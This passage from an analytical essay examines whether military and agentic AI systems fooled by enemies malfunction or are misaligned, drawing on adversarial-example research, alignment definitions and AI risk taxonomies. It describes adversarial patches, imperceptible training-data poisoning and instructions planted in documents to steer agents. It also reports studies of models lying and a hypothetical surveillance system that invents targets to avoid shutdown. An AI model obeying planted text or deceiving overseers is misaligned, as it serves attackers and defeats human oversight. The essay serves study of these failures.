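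The argument is geometric. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, so a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The error set, E, contains the points that the classifier gets wrong. To measure ordinary robustness, researchers add random noise to a picture and ask how likely the result is to fall outside E. To measure adversarial robustness, they ask how likely an unaltered picture is to lie more than a small distance ε from the nearest point of E. Both measurements describe the same set of errors, the first by its size and the second by its distance from unaltered pictures.

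For a linear classifier, which divides the space with a flat boundary, one measurement determines the other:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is the distance from a picture to the nearest error, σ is the strength of the noise added to each pixel value, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts that share into a number of standard deviations. For a share of 1 percent the number is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy is at distance σ√3072, or about 5.54. So if the classifier errs on 1 in 100 noisy copies, it must also err on some picture that is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Random noise rarely produces that picture, because in so many dimensions nearly every direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, but an attacker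 can move directly toward it.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured several image classifiers, most pictures lay about as far from the boundary as the formula predicts. They also applied a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share μ of noisy pictures, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). A classifier that errs on some noisy pictures must therefore have errors near at least half of them.

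If this account is right, a doctored image that fools a classifier exposes the same flaw as an image that fools it through accidental blurring. This suggests that the classifier was already flawed and the attacker only found the flaw. Ford and colleagues similarly argue that errors on randomly corrupted images already show that a model is insecure. As further support, they found that the failed defences they examined had not improved accuracy on noisy images either.

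The same formula shows, however, that ordinary improvement reduces an attacker's opportunities slowly. Cutting the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would be a large improvement by the usual standards of reliability, but it moves the nearest error only a third further away, from 0.23 to 0.31. To double the original distance, engineers would have to cut the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. Two failures can share a cause and still occur at very different rates, so the test-error account does not undermine the no-opponent test. The account helps explain why a system can pass every ordinary trial and remain easy to fool.

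The account also does not cover every kind of deception, because it concerns only small changes that leave the correct label unchanged. An inflatable tank is a different object that produces similar data, so calculations about noise around a photograph of a real tank do not explain why the decoy works.

Ford and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. Adding adversarial examples to the training data, known as adversarial training, made a model better at handling most random corruptions but worse at handling fog and altered contrast. On the most severe contrast test, accuracy fell from about 85 percent to 55 percent. For one model that read handwritten digits, adversarial training increased resistance to small deliberate changes without improving accuracy in noise.

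Later results are similarly mixed. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs and found that those that better resisted deliberate attacks also tended to cope better with random corruptions except, again, changes in contrast. That partly supports the test-error account, although a correlation between designs does not show that fixing one weakness fixes the other. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the naturally difficult photographs. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) may help explain the disagreement. It studies models whose training pictures contain a misleading regularity, such as a background that usually accompanies one label. Earlier work had described a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping when that regularity disappears, but the paper finds that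 adversarial changes can help with both under some conditions.

There is no agreed explanation of why adversarial examples exist. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), which extends the work on naturally difficult photographs to software that locates objects in a scene, lists several possible explanations and calls the question open. One is that such inputs lie in regions where the training data were sparse, which would make them similar to the desert scenes on which a model trained in forests fails. Another is that models rely on patterns that do predict the label in the training data but that a small change to the input can reverse. If this second explanation is right, the classifier learned what its designers gave it to learn and is performing as designed, so its errors could count as a malfunction only because the design was inadequate.

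Researchers still treat the two problems as separate fields. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) describes computer vision work as divided into adversarial robustness and natural robustness, which involves no explicit attacker. This division is weak evidence about the underlying flaw, because it may only reflect how researchers organise their work. It is better evidence that testing for one kind of robustness does not count as testing for the other.

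### How official and technical texts classify it

The glossary of Directive 3000.09 defines a "failure" as an actual or perceived "degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of possible causes includes human error, malfunctions, software coding errors, enemy cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Deception and malfunction are therefore separate causes of failure. The 2012 version already listed malfunctions and enemy cyber attacks separately, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

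The directive's glossary lists decoys and spoofing separately from malfunctions, but this does not establish that a deceived system has not malfunctioned. The glossary also lists software coding errors separately, and hardly anyone would deny that a system with a coding error is malfunctioning in the everyday sense. The directive does not define "malfunction" and apparently uses it for something narrow, such as a part that breaks. The list shows that American officials saw a reason to name decoys and spoofing, but not whether a system that is fooled by them was badly designed. The definition also allows one incident to have several of the listed causes.

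The directive may also not cover all the relevant software. It covers only weapon systems, which arguably leaves out a decision-support program that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no revised version appears to have come out by early December.

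*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates intentional failures, which an adversary causes in order to subvert a system, from unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The eleven intentional failures include adversarial examples in the physical world, such as eyewear printed to fool face recognition. The paper notes that this kind of attack requires no unauthorised access to the system. The six unintentional failures include incomplete testing, shifts between the test environment and the real one, and natural adversarial examples.

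This taxonomy is the clearest precedent for treating enemy deception as something other than malfunction. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, it led Microsoft to change its development process so that engineers consider possible attacks on a machine-learning system before deploying it. Yet the taxonomy sorts failures by who caused them, so the same flaw can lead to either an intentional or an unintentional failure. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers had come to associate snow with shovels and wood with nails. When a classifier mislabels a vehicle because of its background, the failure is unintentional if the driver parked there by chance. It is intentional if an enemy who had studied the classifier told the driver to park there, even though the photograph and the wrong label are the same.

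Gilmer and colleagues accept this consequence. Under the definition they adopt, an input is adversarial if an adversary supplied it, whether or not it is unusual. That is a sensible way to describe an event, but the fault in the classifier is the same whether or not an adversary supplied the input.

### Separating a defect from an unavoidable deception

To decide whether a deceived system is malfunctioning, it is more useful to ask whether it was already defective before the enemy acted than whether anyone intended the failure. If a malfunction is a failure that nobody intended, deception doesn't count as one, because the enemy intended it. But that definition doesn't distinguish the error from the flaw behind it. When a classifier overlooks a truck because of a patch, the enemy intended the error, but nobody intended the classifier's blind spot, which existed before the enemy found it.

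By the competent-observer test, the classifier that missed the patched truck was defective, since a trained person would have seen the truck. The argument from selection still holds here, since the enemy made a rare error frequent and well timed. But it doesn't show that the system was sound, because the enemy was exploiting a defect that already existed.

If the battery's counterfeit echoes were perfect, they exposed no such blind spot, because neither a radar operator nor a more capable classifier could have done better with the same data. In this case, the argument that deception is not malfunction succeeds, at least for the classifier.

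The comparison should cover confidence as well as labels. An experienced operator might judge from the raw echoes that they were probably missiles, but add that a good transmitter could produce the same picture. If the software displayed the same label with 99 percent certainty, the label would be an excusable mistake, but that level of certainty would be unjustified. A system that cannot express the operator's doubt has a defect even when the decoy is perfect.

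Defenders of the unfit-for-purpose objection can also apply it to the whole battery instead of the classifier. Perhaps nobody could have detected the deception from one radar's data, but somebody decided that those data were enough to launch on. Whether that was a design fault depends on what else was practical. If a second radar across the valley would have shown an empty sky, and the designers left it out to save money, the battery was inadequate even though each of its parts worked. If the enemy had deceived both radars with matching echoes, and there was no time for another check within half a minute, it is hard to name anything the designers should have done differently, except not build a system that recommends firing so quickly. Some critics of such weapons would say they should not have built it. That is a serious argument, but it is about whether to rely on the machine at all, and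 calling the battery broken would obscure it.

The answer can also change with time. On the first night, it may be that no practical design would have caught the counterfeit echoes. Afterwards, the defenders can search their recordings for traces of the transmitter or change the conditions for firing. If the battery fires at the same echoes a month later because nobody changed anything, its owners are using a design they know is inadequate.

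## Is a deceived system a misaligned system?

When the imaginary air-defence battery fires at counterfeit missiles, it is still pursuing its operators' goal of stopping missiles, but it is mistaken about what is in the sky. Alignment researchers draw a similar line between what a system is trying to do and what it knows. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano compares it to a human assistant, who may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. Knowing more would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. Christiano later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the stereotypical misaligned system works at cross purposes to humanity, for example by trying to make as many paperclips as possible.

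By this definition, a battery that receives false radar data is still aligned. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) draw a compatible distinction in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which lists sensing failures separately from misaligned goals among the ways that people can lose control.

One could instead define alignment by results, so that a system is aligned only if its operators have no cause to regret using it. The battery would fail that test, as would one with a cracked circuit board, so the definition would not distinguish either of them from a machine that works against its owners.

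### The same shot for different reasons

Suppose the battery's software weighs the chance that the echoes are real against the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability it assigns to a real missile, B the benefit of firing at a real missile, and C the harm of firing at nothing. Firing is the better choice when

pB > (1 − p)C.

The operators think a needless launch over a neutral country would do as much harm (C) as stopping a missile would do good (B). The battery should therefore fire only if p, the estimated probability that the missile is real, is above 50 percent. The enemy's counterfeit echoes raise p to 95 percent without changing B or C, so the software recommends firing.

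A second, hypothetical battery has a better classifier, which correctly labels the echoes as counterfeit and puts p close to zero. But when training its software in simulation, the developers mistakenly rewarded every launch, even when there was nothing to hit. The software therefore assigns a positive value to a launch at nothing, so C is negative and the inequality holds for any p. This battery also recommends firing, and its interceptor could come down on the same town.

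The correct-belief test distinguishes the two cases. The deceived battery would have held its fire if it had identified the echoes correctly, whereas the second battery did identify them correctly and fired anyway. Investigators could check this by replaying the recording to each system with the correct label supplied. The officer on duty could not have told the two cases apart, because both screens showed a recommendation to intercept.

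A system can form a false belief without being deceived by an enemy. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after false sensor readings led flight-control software to calculate that the nose was too high. The software pushed the nose down, as its designers intended when the nose really was too high. The correct-belief test gives the same result for this malfunction as for the deceived battery. The test can help rule out misalignment, but it cannot show that anyone deceived the system.

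Even invented examples can be hard to classify. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical drone meant to track enemy movements that follows humanitarian convoys because it interprets them as suspicious. The paper presents this as a wrongly learned goal, but it could equally be a false belief. If the drone mistakes aid trucks for military ones, its goal may be fine, but if it recognises them as aid trucks and follows them anyway, it has learned to track something other than the enemy.

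### Has the classifier learned the wrong concept?

A classifier that identifies tanks by features no person would use has arguably learned to find things that usually accompany tanks, when its operators wanted it to find the tanks themselves. If so, an enemy who copies or removes those features is exploiting a system that had learned to find the wrong thing from the start. This resembles a recognised source of misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "specification gaming" for cases in which a flawed reward or flawed training data give a system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes.

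The main evidence that classifiers learn such features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label:

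E[y · f(x)] > 0

E stands for the average over all pictures. The feature is also robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. For example, suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 on ordinary pictures and an attacker can lower that average by 0.5. Under attack, the feature averages −0.2 and points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

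To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "frog". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

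The small alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the category, not just meaningless quirks of the first classifier, because the new classifier learned from them to identify real photographs. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, it got 63.3 percent of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent after normal training. It still got 43.7 percent right when they chose the wrong labels by a fixed rule, such as calling every dog a frog, even though the visible shapes then consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

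This makes the wrong-concept objection stronger than it first appears. The classifier did what its developers rewarded, and they did not restrict it to the features that people use. A tank classifier could rely on a faint but real regularity that distinguishes tanks from trucks in photographs. An enemy could then fool it by printing the opposite pattern on a tarpaulin.

Other researchers questioned how much the experiment explains. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88 percent accuracy in the random-label version. The fixed-rule version avoids this problem because its robust features point to the wrong label. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the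 classifier's concept would be closer to the human one, but it would rely too heavily on easily altered details.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples exploit flaws specific to one network rather than features that networks share. Nakkiran searched for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled the target 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for alterations made by the standard method. A classifier trained on Nakkiran's altered pictures learned nothing useful about real ones. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such bugs exist but argued that removing them would not be enough, because models must also learn the right features.

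In a war, an adversarial patch on a truck would probably rely more on non-robust features than on bugs, because it has to work from different angles and in changing light, often against a model the enemy has never seen. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploit non-robust features. When they flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered pictures, about 95 percent of the standard adversarial examples kept their false label, but about 86 percent of those built to exploit bugs went back to the correct one. However, these experiments used faint changes to small pictures, not printed patches.

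Another explanation is that the fault lies in how a network stores its concepts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) starts by observing that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with one another. An attacker can then activate the "tank" feature by altering unrelated features that overlap with it. Such a classifier could have a sensible concept of a tank and still be easy to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that this interference is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. Adversarial training makes a model abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store in the same space.

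The wrong-concept objection therefore has little force in cases of bugs or interference, and none in the case of a good decoy, since a person with the right concept would also take the decoy for a tank. It is strongest when a patch manipulates non-robust features. Shah and colleagues count harmful behaviour as misaligned if it happens for "intrinsic reasons", which lie in the system or its training, and as a mistake if the reasons lie in the outside world. A reason can be intrinsic even if the system can't state it, provided that researchers could in principle read it from the network's internal activity. Researchers could discover by examining the classifier that it relies on a faint texture, but not that a tank is inflatable. By this standard, the failure on the patched truck is at least partly misalignment.

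That standard is broader than the definition used here, which requires the system to pursue something unintended. The fooled classifier could be described as wrongly reporting a tank or as correctly reporting the texture it learned to detect. Both descriptions predict the same label for every picture, so no test of the classifier alone can favour either. The behaviour of a larger system containing the classifier could provide evidence. If a second sensor shows that the object is a truck and the system drops it as a target, the system was targeting tanks and using the texture to identify them. If it continues to attack, the texture has become its goal. Without such evidence, "malfunction" is the better word, because the classifier is bad at recognising tanks and there is no sign that it is pursuing anything else.

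Ilyas and colleagues use the word "misalignment" for a mismatch between two measures of how much a picture has changed, not for a system having the wrong goal. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the human measure and the one implied by the data. They conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", since people decide which changes ought not to matter.

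### Obeying an instruction from the enemy

A language-model agent can take actions, such as searching files or sending messages, as well as answer questions. If it obeys a sentence planted in a captured document, like the one about leaving a bridge off every target list, it advances the enemy's aim. The enemy does not need access to the channel between the agent and its user. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record.

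Developers still treat this problem as unsolved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, the civilian equivalent of the missing bridge, an attacker plants text in a marketing email to get an agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from a summary.

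The agent could be obeying because it was deceived. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to get what the person wants and is wrong only about what that is. Similarly, an agent that mistakes the planted sentence for an order from its commander is trying to obey its commander, and a forged order could fool a human staff officer in the same way. Researchers can easily run the correct-belief test here by clearly labeling the document as the enemy's work and checking whether the agent still obeys the planted sentence. If it stops, its error was a false belief about who was giving the order.

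If the agent obeys even then, a false belief about the author no longer explains its behaviour. A better word is capture, which means an outsider directs the system while its operators think they are still in charge. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares such an agent to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that has its user's authority and is led by untrusted input to use it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls the underlying problem an authority mismatch, because the text steers the agent even though its source has no right to steer it.

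Capture differs from enemy deception because it changes what the agent is working towards. It also differs from a lasting misaligned goal, since the agent may return to its operators' task once the document is gone. But its readiness to obey strangers does last, and was there before the enemy wrote anything. If the model was right to obey nearly every instruction in training, "follow instructions" and "follow the operator's instructions" would have produced the same behaviour, and it could have learned the wrong one. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and treat it as a second source of misalignment. But if the model simply can't tell instructions from data, as *Ring-0 by Default* maintains, its readiness to obey looks more like a lack of ability, and so a malfunction. That explanation is less convincing when the model obeys a document clearly labelled as the enemy's.

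Some agents also save notes for later use. An enemy who gets an instruction into those notes can influence the agent long after the original document is gone, and this influence starts to resemble a lasting bad goal.

### When an enemy causes the flaw

An enemy who can reach the training data can cause a lasting flaw directly. Nakkiran points out that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues implies a way to poison the data. If an attacker imperceptibly altered every picture in the CIFAR-10 training set and left all the labels correct, the resulting classifier would give systematically shifted answers 43.7 percent of the time, calling a cat a bird and a dog a deer. Someone checking the training set by eye would see nothing wrong. The attack is possible in principle but would not be easy, because an attacker could rarely alter every picture.

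Poisoning could also corrupt a goal. Suppose developers train a targeting model on records of past strikes, and an enemy has falsified the records so that attacks on its fuel trucks always appear to have failed. The model might learn to avoid fuel trucks even when it identifies them correctly and its operators want them destroyed. If it avoided them because it predicted that the attack would fail, it would still have a false belief. But if it had learned to avoid them regardless of whether it predicted success, the enemy would have made it misaligned.

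A system can therefore be misaligned because of enemy action. Whether it is misaligned depends on what is wrong with it now, not on how the flaw came about. Similarly, an engineer can describe a crack in a bridge without knowing whether frost or a saboteur made it. Shah and colleagues list incorrect training inputs among the possible causes of misalignment, and their classification does not depend on who supplied those inputs.

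| What is wrong | Example with no opponent | Example caused by an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief about the present scene | Software takes sun glare for a missile | Software takes a counterfeit echo for a missile |
| A lasting fault in recognising things | A classifier associates snow with shovels | Poisoned pictures teach a classifier to call cats birds |
| An instruction from someone without authority | An agent carries out an old order it finds in a file | An agent obeys a sentence that the enemy planted |
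| A lasting wrong goal | A careless reward teaches a battery to value launches | Falsified records teach a model to spare fuel trucks |

Only the counterfeit echo is clearly enemy deception as defined here. The deceived battery works as well as it did before once the enemy switches off the transmitter, but the model that spares fuel trucks would keep sparing them even after the enemy had surrendered.

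### Misaligned systems that deceive or are deceived

A misaligned system could itself deceive its operators about the battlefield. Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance system that performs well in tests but in service reports targets that do not exist, so that nobody shuts it down for underperforming. On an officer's screen, an invented target could look exactly like one created by an enemy decoy. But the surveillance system fails the correct-belief test, because it identified the scene correctly and reported something else. The people who read its reports have the false beliefs. If an automated weapon relies on those reports, the weapon's software has a false belief too, although no enemy took part.

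The scenario is hypothetical, but language models have lied in simpler settings. In simulations described by Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues found that models deceived without being told to and that stronger reasoning did not prevent it. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 38 models tested lied at least once in a game where lying helped them win, though some models had as few as two trials.

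An enemy could also exploit a misaligned tendency that it knows about. A third battery's training might have penalised needless launches far too lightly, so that it treats C as one-fiftieth of B. It would then fire whenever p is above about 2 percent, although its operators would want it to wait for 50 percent. An enemy who knows this needs only a very poor counterfeit, one that raises p from 1 percent to 3 percent.

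The correct-belief test doesn't detect this fault, because the third battery, like the deceived one, would have held its fire if it had known that the sky was empty. We also need to ask whether the system did what its operators would have wanted, given what it believed. The deceived battery did, because its operators would want it to fire at a 95 percent chance of a missile. The third battery did not, so its failure involved both deception and misalignment. Shah and colleagues likewise expect many real cases to be mixtures.

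Sometimes the enemy would not need to deceive the system. If a decision-support model tends to escalate, as the language models in simulated crises did, an enemy who wants a wider war could get it to recommend bombing an airfield by flying one real drone across the border. The model's information would be accurate, so the enemy would be exploiting only its misalignment.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose agents

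For a narrow perception system, the boundary between deception and misalignment is fairly clear. A radar classifier produces a label and perhaps a probability, while people choose the rule that turns these into a recommendation to fire. In the inequality above, the classifier supplies p, and B and C belong to the rule. Christiano notes that it may not be meaningful to ask whether a system with very low capabilities is aligned. A classifier fooled by a counterfeit echo has only misidentified the echo. The main doubtful case is patches that manipulate non-robust features, and even there the doubt is largely about how to describe a fault in recognition.

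A general-purpose agent may have no separate place where it stores its goals, and investigators cannot identify them from the objective used in training. Christiano points out that evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet people are not motivated to have as many descendants as possible. An agent's beliefs about what its operators want also partly guide its behaviour, and an enemy can deceive it about their wishes as easily as about a bridge. An agent that acts on a forged change of orders has false information, but it may behave just like an agent with a new goal.

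Training can also shape beliefs to suit a reward. Shah and colleagues imagine a share-trading system whose developers reward it for making money and penalise it when they catch it using inside information. Such training might select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. They classify this as misalignment, although the fault is in a belief. Similarly, a military targeting model might earn a reward for every target it confirms and lose points whenever it reports doubt. It could learn to treat possible targets as certain. It would pass the correct-belief test, because it would not attack an object that it recognised as a dummy, and it would also have done what its operators wanted given what it believed. An enemy could then fool it with a crude inflatable tank, and investigators who blamed only the tank would overlook how the reward had made the model overconfident.

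## Misuse, security and the laws of war as existing places for deception

A good decoy can fool a system that has neither a defect nor a wrong goal. Enemy deception may still fit an existing category, because malfunction and misalignment are only two of the many terms people use to classify AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository* and found that terms were used inconsistently, sometimes with one word for different problems or several words for the same problem. These frameworks could already include enemy deception as a form of misuse or as an attack on a system's security. Lawyers had also classified deception in war long before anyone classified AI risks.

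### Google DeepMind's four areas

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided the ways AI could seriously harm humanity into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A mistake is a short series of outputs that causes harm the system did not know it would cause. Structural risks come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault. They drew these lines where they expected the remedies to differ, which depends partly on whether the user has bad intentions, as in misuse, the AI does, as in misalignment, or no one does.

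The enemy who sent false echoes to the imaginary air-defence battery had bad intentions but was neither the battery's user nor its AI. Shah and colleagues compare their definition of misuse to an older definition of "malicious use", which also covers someone who compromises an AI system to harm somebody else's security. But "compromise" usually means breaking in, which the enemy did not do. The failure was not structural either, because one person could have prevented it by switching off the transmitter.

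That leaves mistakes, and the battery's launch fits the definition. The software lacked the information that the interceptors would have nothing to hit, and the reason lay in its surroundings. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral.

The launch fits their reasoning about mistakes much less well. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm far less often than misuse or misalignment does, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. They therefore leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. They do name military applications as one of two settings where a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm, because competition may push armies to deploy AI despite the stakes, but they do not mention an enemy who causes the mistake on purpose.

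Elsewhere in the paper, in a passage on computer security, Shah and colleagues warn that hostile outsiders can compromise a system even if it is not misaligned, for example by prompt injection. They recommend treating the AI like an employee who might turn against the organisation, with limited access and constant logging. Citing the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, they report in their chapter on misuse that after a decade of work and over 9,000 papers, an attacker with full access to an image classifier can still fool it easily.

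Google DeepMind did not overlook such attackers. Shah and colleagues call their four areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and suggest combining the remedies from each area involved in a mixed case. A military could treat the battery's launch as a mistake that an outsider induced, and draw on both safety engineering and computer security. The scheme has no area in which the adversary is an outsider, but by its own logic it needs one only if such an adversary calls for different remedies. The claim that enemy deception is a third kind of failure depends on the same condition.

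### Schemes that give attacks their own place

Other classification schemes have covered attacks by hostile outsiders for years. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, sorted AI risks by whether someone caused them on purpose or by mistake, and whether they arose before or after deployment. An enemy decoy belongs with the risks caused on purpose after deployment, where Aliman and colleagues put attacks that evade software for detecting people or fool self-driving cars. Nearly all the examples they knew of came from researchers demonstrating a weakness, although they thought undisclosed attacks might already be happening. The taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues, which lists intentional failures separately, makes a similar division.

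The scheme closest to military use comes from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Puscas's *AI and International Security* (2023) separates the risks of the technology itself from its effects on relations between states, such as miscalculation and escalation. It divides the technology's risks into three kinds: safety failures, which are unintended; cybersecurity risks, which come from deliberate attacks; and human–machine interaction risks, which arise when people trust a system too much or too little. It also divides attacks by what they damage. Attacks on confidentiality extract information about a model, attacks on availability slow or stop it, and attacks on integrity make it give wrong answers. Poisoned training data and adversarial patches are attacks on integrity.

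Puscas illustrates the scheme with an armed drone looking for a convoy of military vehicles. In one version, an intruder breaks into the drone's classification model and changes which objects count as enemy. The drone then classifies civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence, and its hurried remote operators approve the strikes. In the other, a "rogue actor" who cannot break in paints military insignia on the buses and different markings on the real targets. The software again identifies the buses as targets and misses the convoy, but the operators realise what has happened and switch off the target recognition.

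The painted buses are a clear case of enemy deception, since the operation both fabricated and hid things, yet Puscas classes them as a cybersecurity risk alongside the tampering. That makes sense if the point is to separate deliberate attacks from accidents. It is less helpful for stopping the next attack, because a specialist who monitors a computer network will not notice someone painting a bus.

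The repository by Slattery and colleagues sorts each risk twice, by the harm it does and by how it comes about. When sorted by harm, a decoy fits most naturally in the subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks, which includes manipulation that makes a system behave unsafely. Another domain covers malicious actors and misuse, but its entries all concern people who use AI to do harm, for example to develop weapons or run scams. The officer's approval of the launch might belong elsewhere, under overreliance.

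The sorting by cause records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The false echoes would be coded as human, intentional and after deployment. A criminal's use of a chatbot to plan an attack would be coded the same way, so this part of the scheme does not separate deception from misuse. Someone else could reasonably code the same launch as an unintended decision by the AI. Coders can also choose "other", which covers risks that arise between people and machines as well as unclear cases. Slattery and colleagues used it for 21 percent of the risks they coded and acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and machine behaviour acting together.

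### Why auditors separate attacks from unreliability

None of these schemes explains why the attacker's intention should matter to someone examining the machine. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives a practical reason. Eticas audits AI systems for companies and public bodies, and its July 2026 taxonomy puts unintentional failures under "Reliability" and attacks under "Security and Misuse" because quality assurance and threat modelling are different disciplines. Quality assurance measures how a system performs under expected conditions, while threat modelling examines who might attack it, what they want and what they can do.

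The auditors apply a similar rule to the smallest units of their taxonomy. They split a risk in two if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks that they would always test together. Under that rule, decoys and fog are separate risks if testing how a system copes with each takes different methods, regardless of whether a fooled classifier counts as defective.

A privacy example from the same paper illustrates why an auditor needs to vary the attacker's effort. Researchers put email addresses into a conversation with an early version of GPT-4, now several generations old, and measured how often the model revealed them. It revealed none when it had seen no example of such a disclosure, but revealed them in 51 percent of trials after one example and in 84 percent after three. Someone who ran only the first test would have called the model safe. Galdon Clavell and colleagues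 therefore grade a system by its worst result rather than its average.

The taxonomy also suggests an objection to treating enemy deception as a category. Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish a risk, meaning the harm itself, from the mechanisms that cause it. For instance, a leak of personal data is one risk, whether the model repeats something from its training or from the current conversation. One could similarly say that the risk is a weapon striking the wrong thing, and that decoys and fog are two mechanisms that cause it. On that view, however, malfunction and misalignment are mechanisms too, so deception can still be a category alongside them.

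| Scheme | How it sorts risks | Where an enemy decoy would go | What else is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | By features that affect the remedy, including who has bad intent | Mistakes, by the definition; hostile outsiders appear under security measures | A joke told to someone at a funeral |
| Aliman and colleagues | By intention and timing | On purpose, after deployment | Attacks that overload a commercial AI service |
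| Puscas | By source of failure, then by what an attack damages | Cybersecurity, under attacks on integrity | Poisoned training data |
| Slattery and colleagues, by harm | By area of impact | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Theft of data from an AI system |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | By who or what caused the risk, intention and timing | Human, intentional, after deployment | A criminal's use of a chatbot |
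| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | By area of harm, split where test methods differ | Attacks specific to AI, under security and misuse | Copying a model without permission |

Most of these schemes would call an enemy decoy some kind of attack, so they already distinguish an opponent's trick from an accident. That category fits an adversarial patch well, because the patch exploits a weakness in the model, but it fits a perfect decoy less well. Slattery and colleagues define their security subdomain by vulnerabilities that someone can exploit in AI systems, development tools and hardware. If no classifier could have told the counterfeit echoes from real ones, it is hard to say which of these was vulnerable. The category is also very broad. It covers both decoys and stolen models, so classifying an incident this way shows that there was an adversary, but not whether the adversary touched the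 system.

### Are safety and security separate fields?

Researchers often treat accidents as a matter of AI safety and attacks as a matter of AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding intentional attacks. In its examples, a self-driving car that must cope with a sudden downpour has a safety problem, and one that receives a spoofed satellite-navigation signal has a security problem. The imaginary battery clearly has a security problem.

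In practice, the terms "safety" and "security" are used less neatly than this. According to Lin and colleagues, AI safety grew out of worries about future machines with superhuman abilities, which began in the mid-2000s. The term therefore came to cover almost any harm that AI might do. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which many governments supported, includes malicious use under safety. It also describes security as resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks, which describes hacking a radar better than placing a decoy in front of it.

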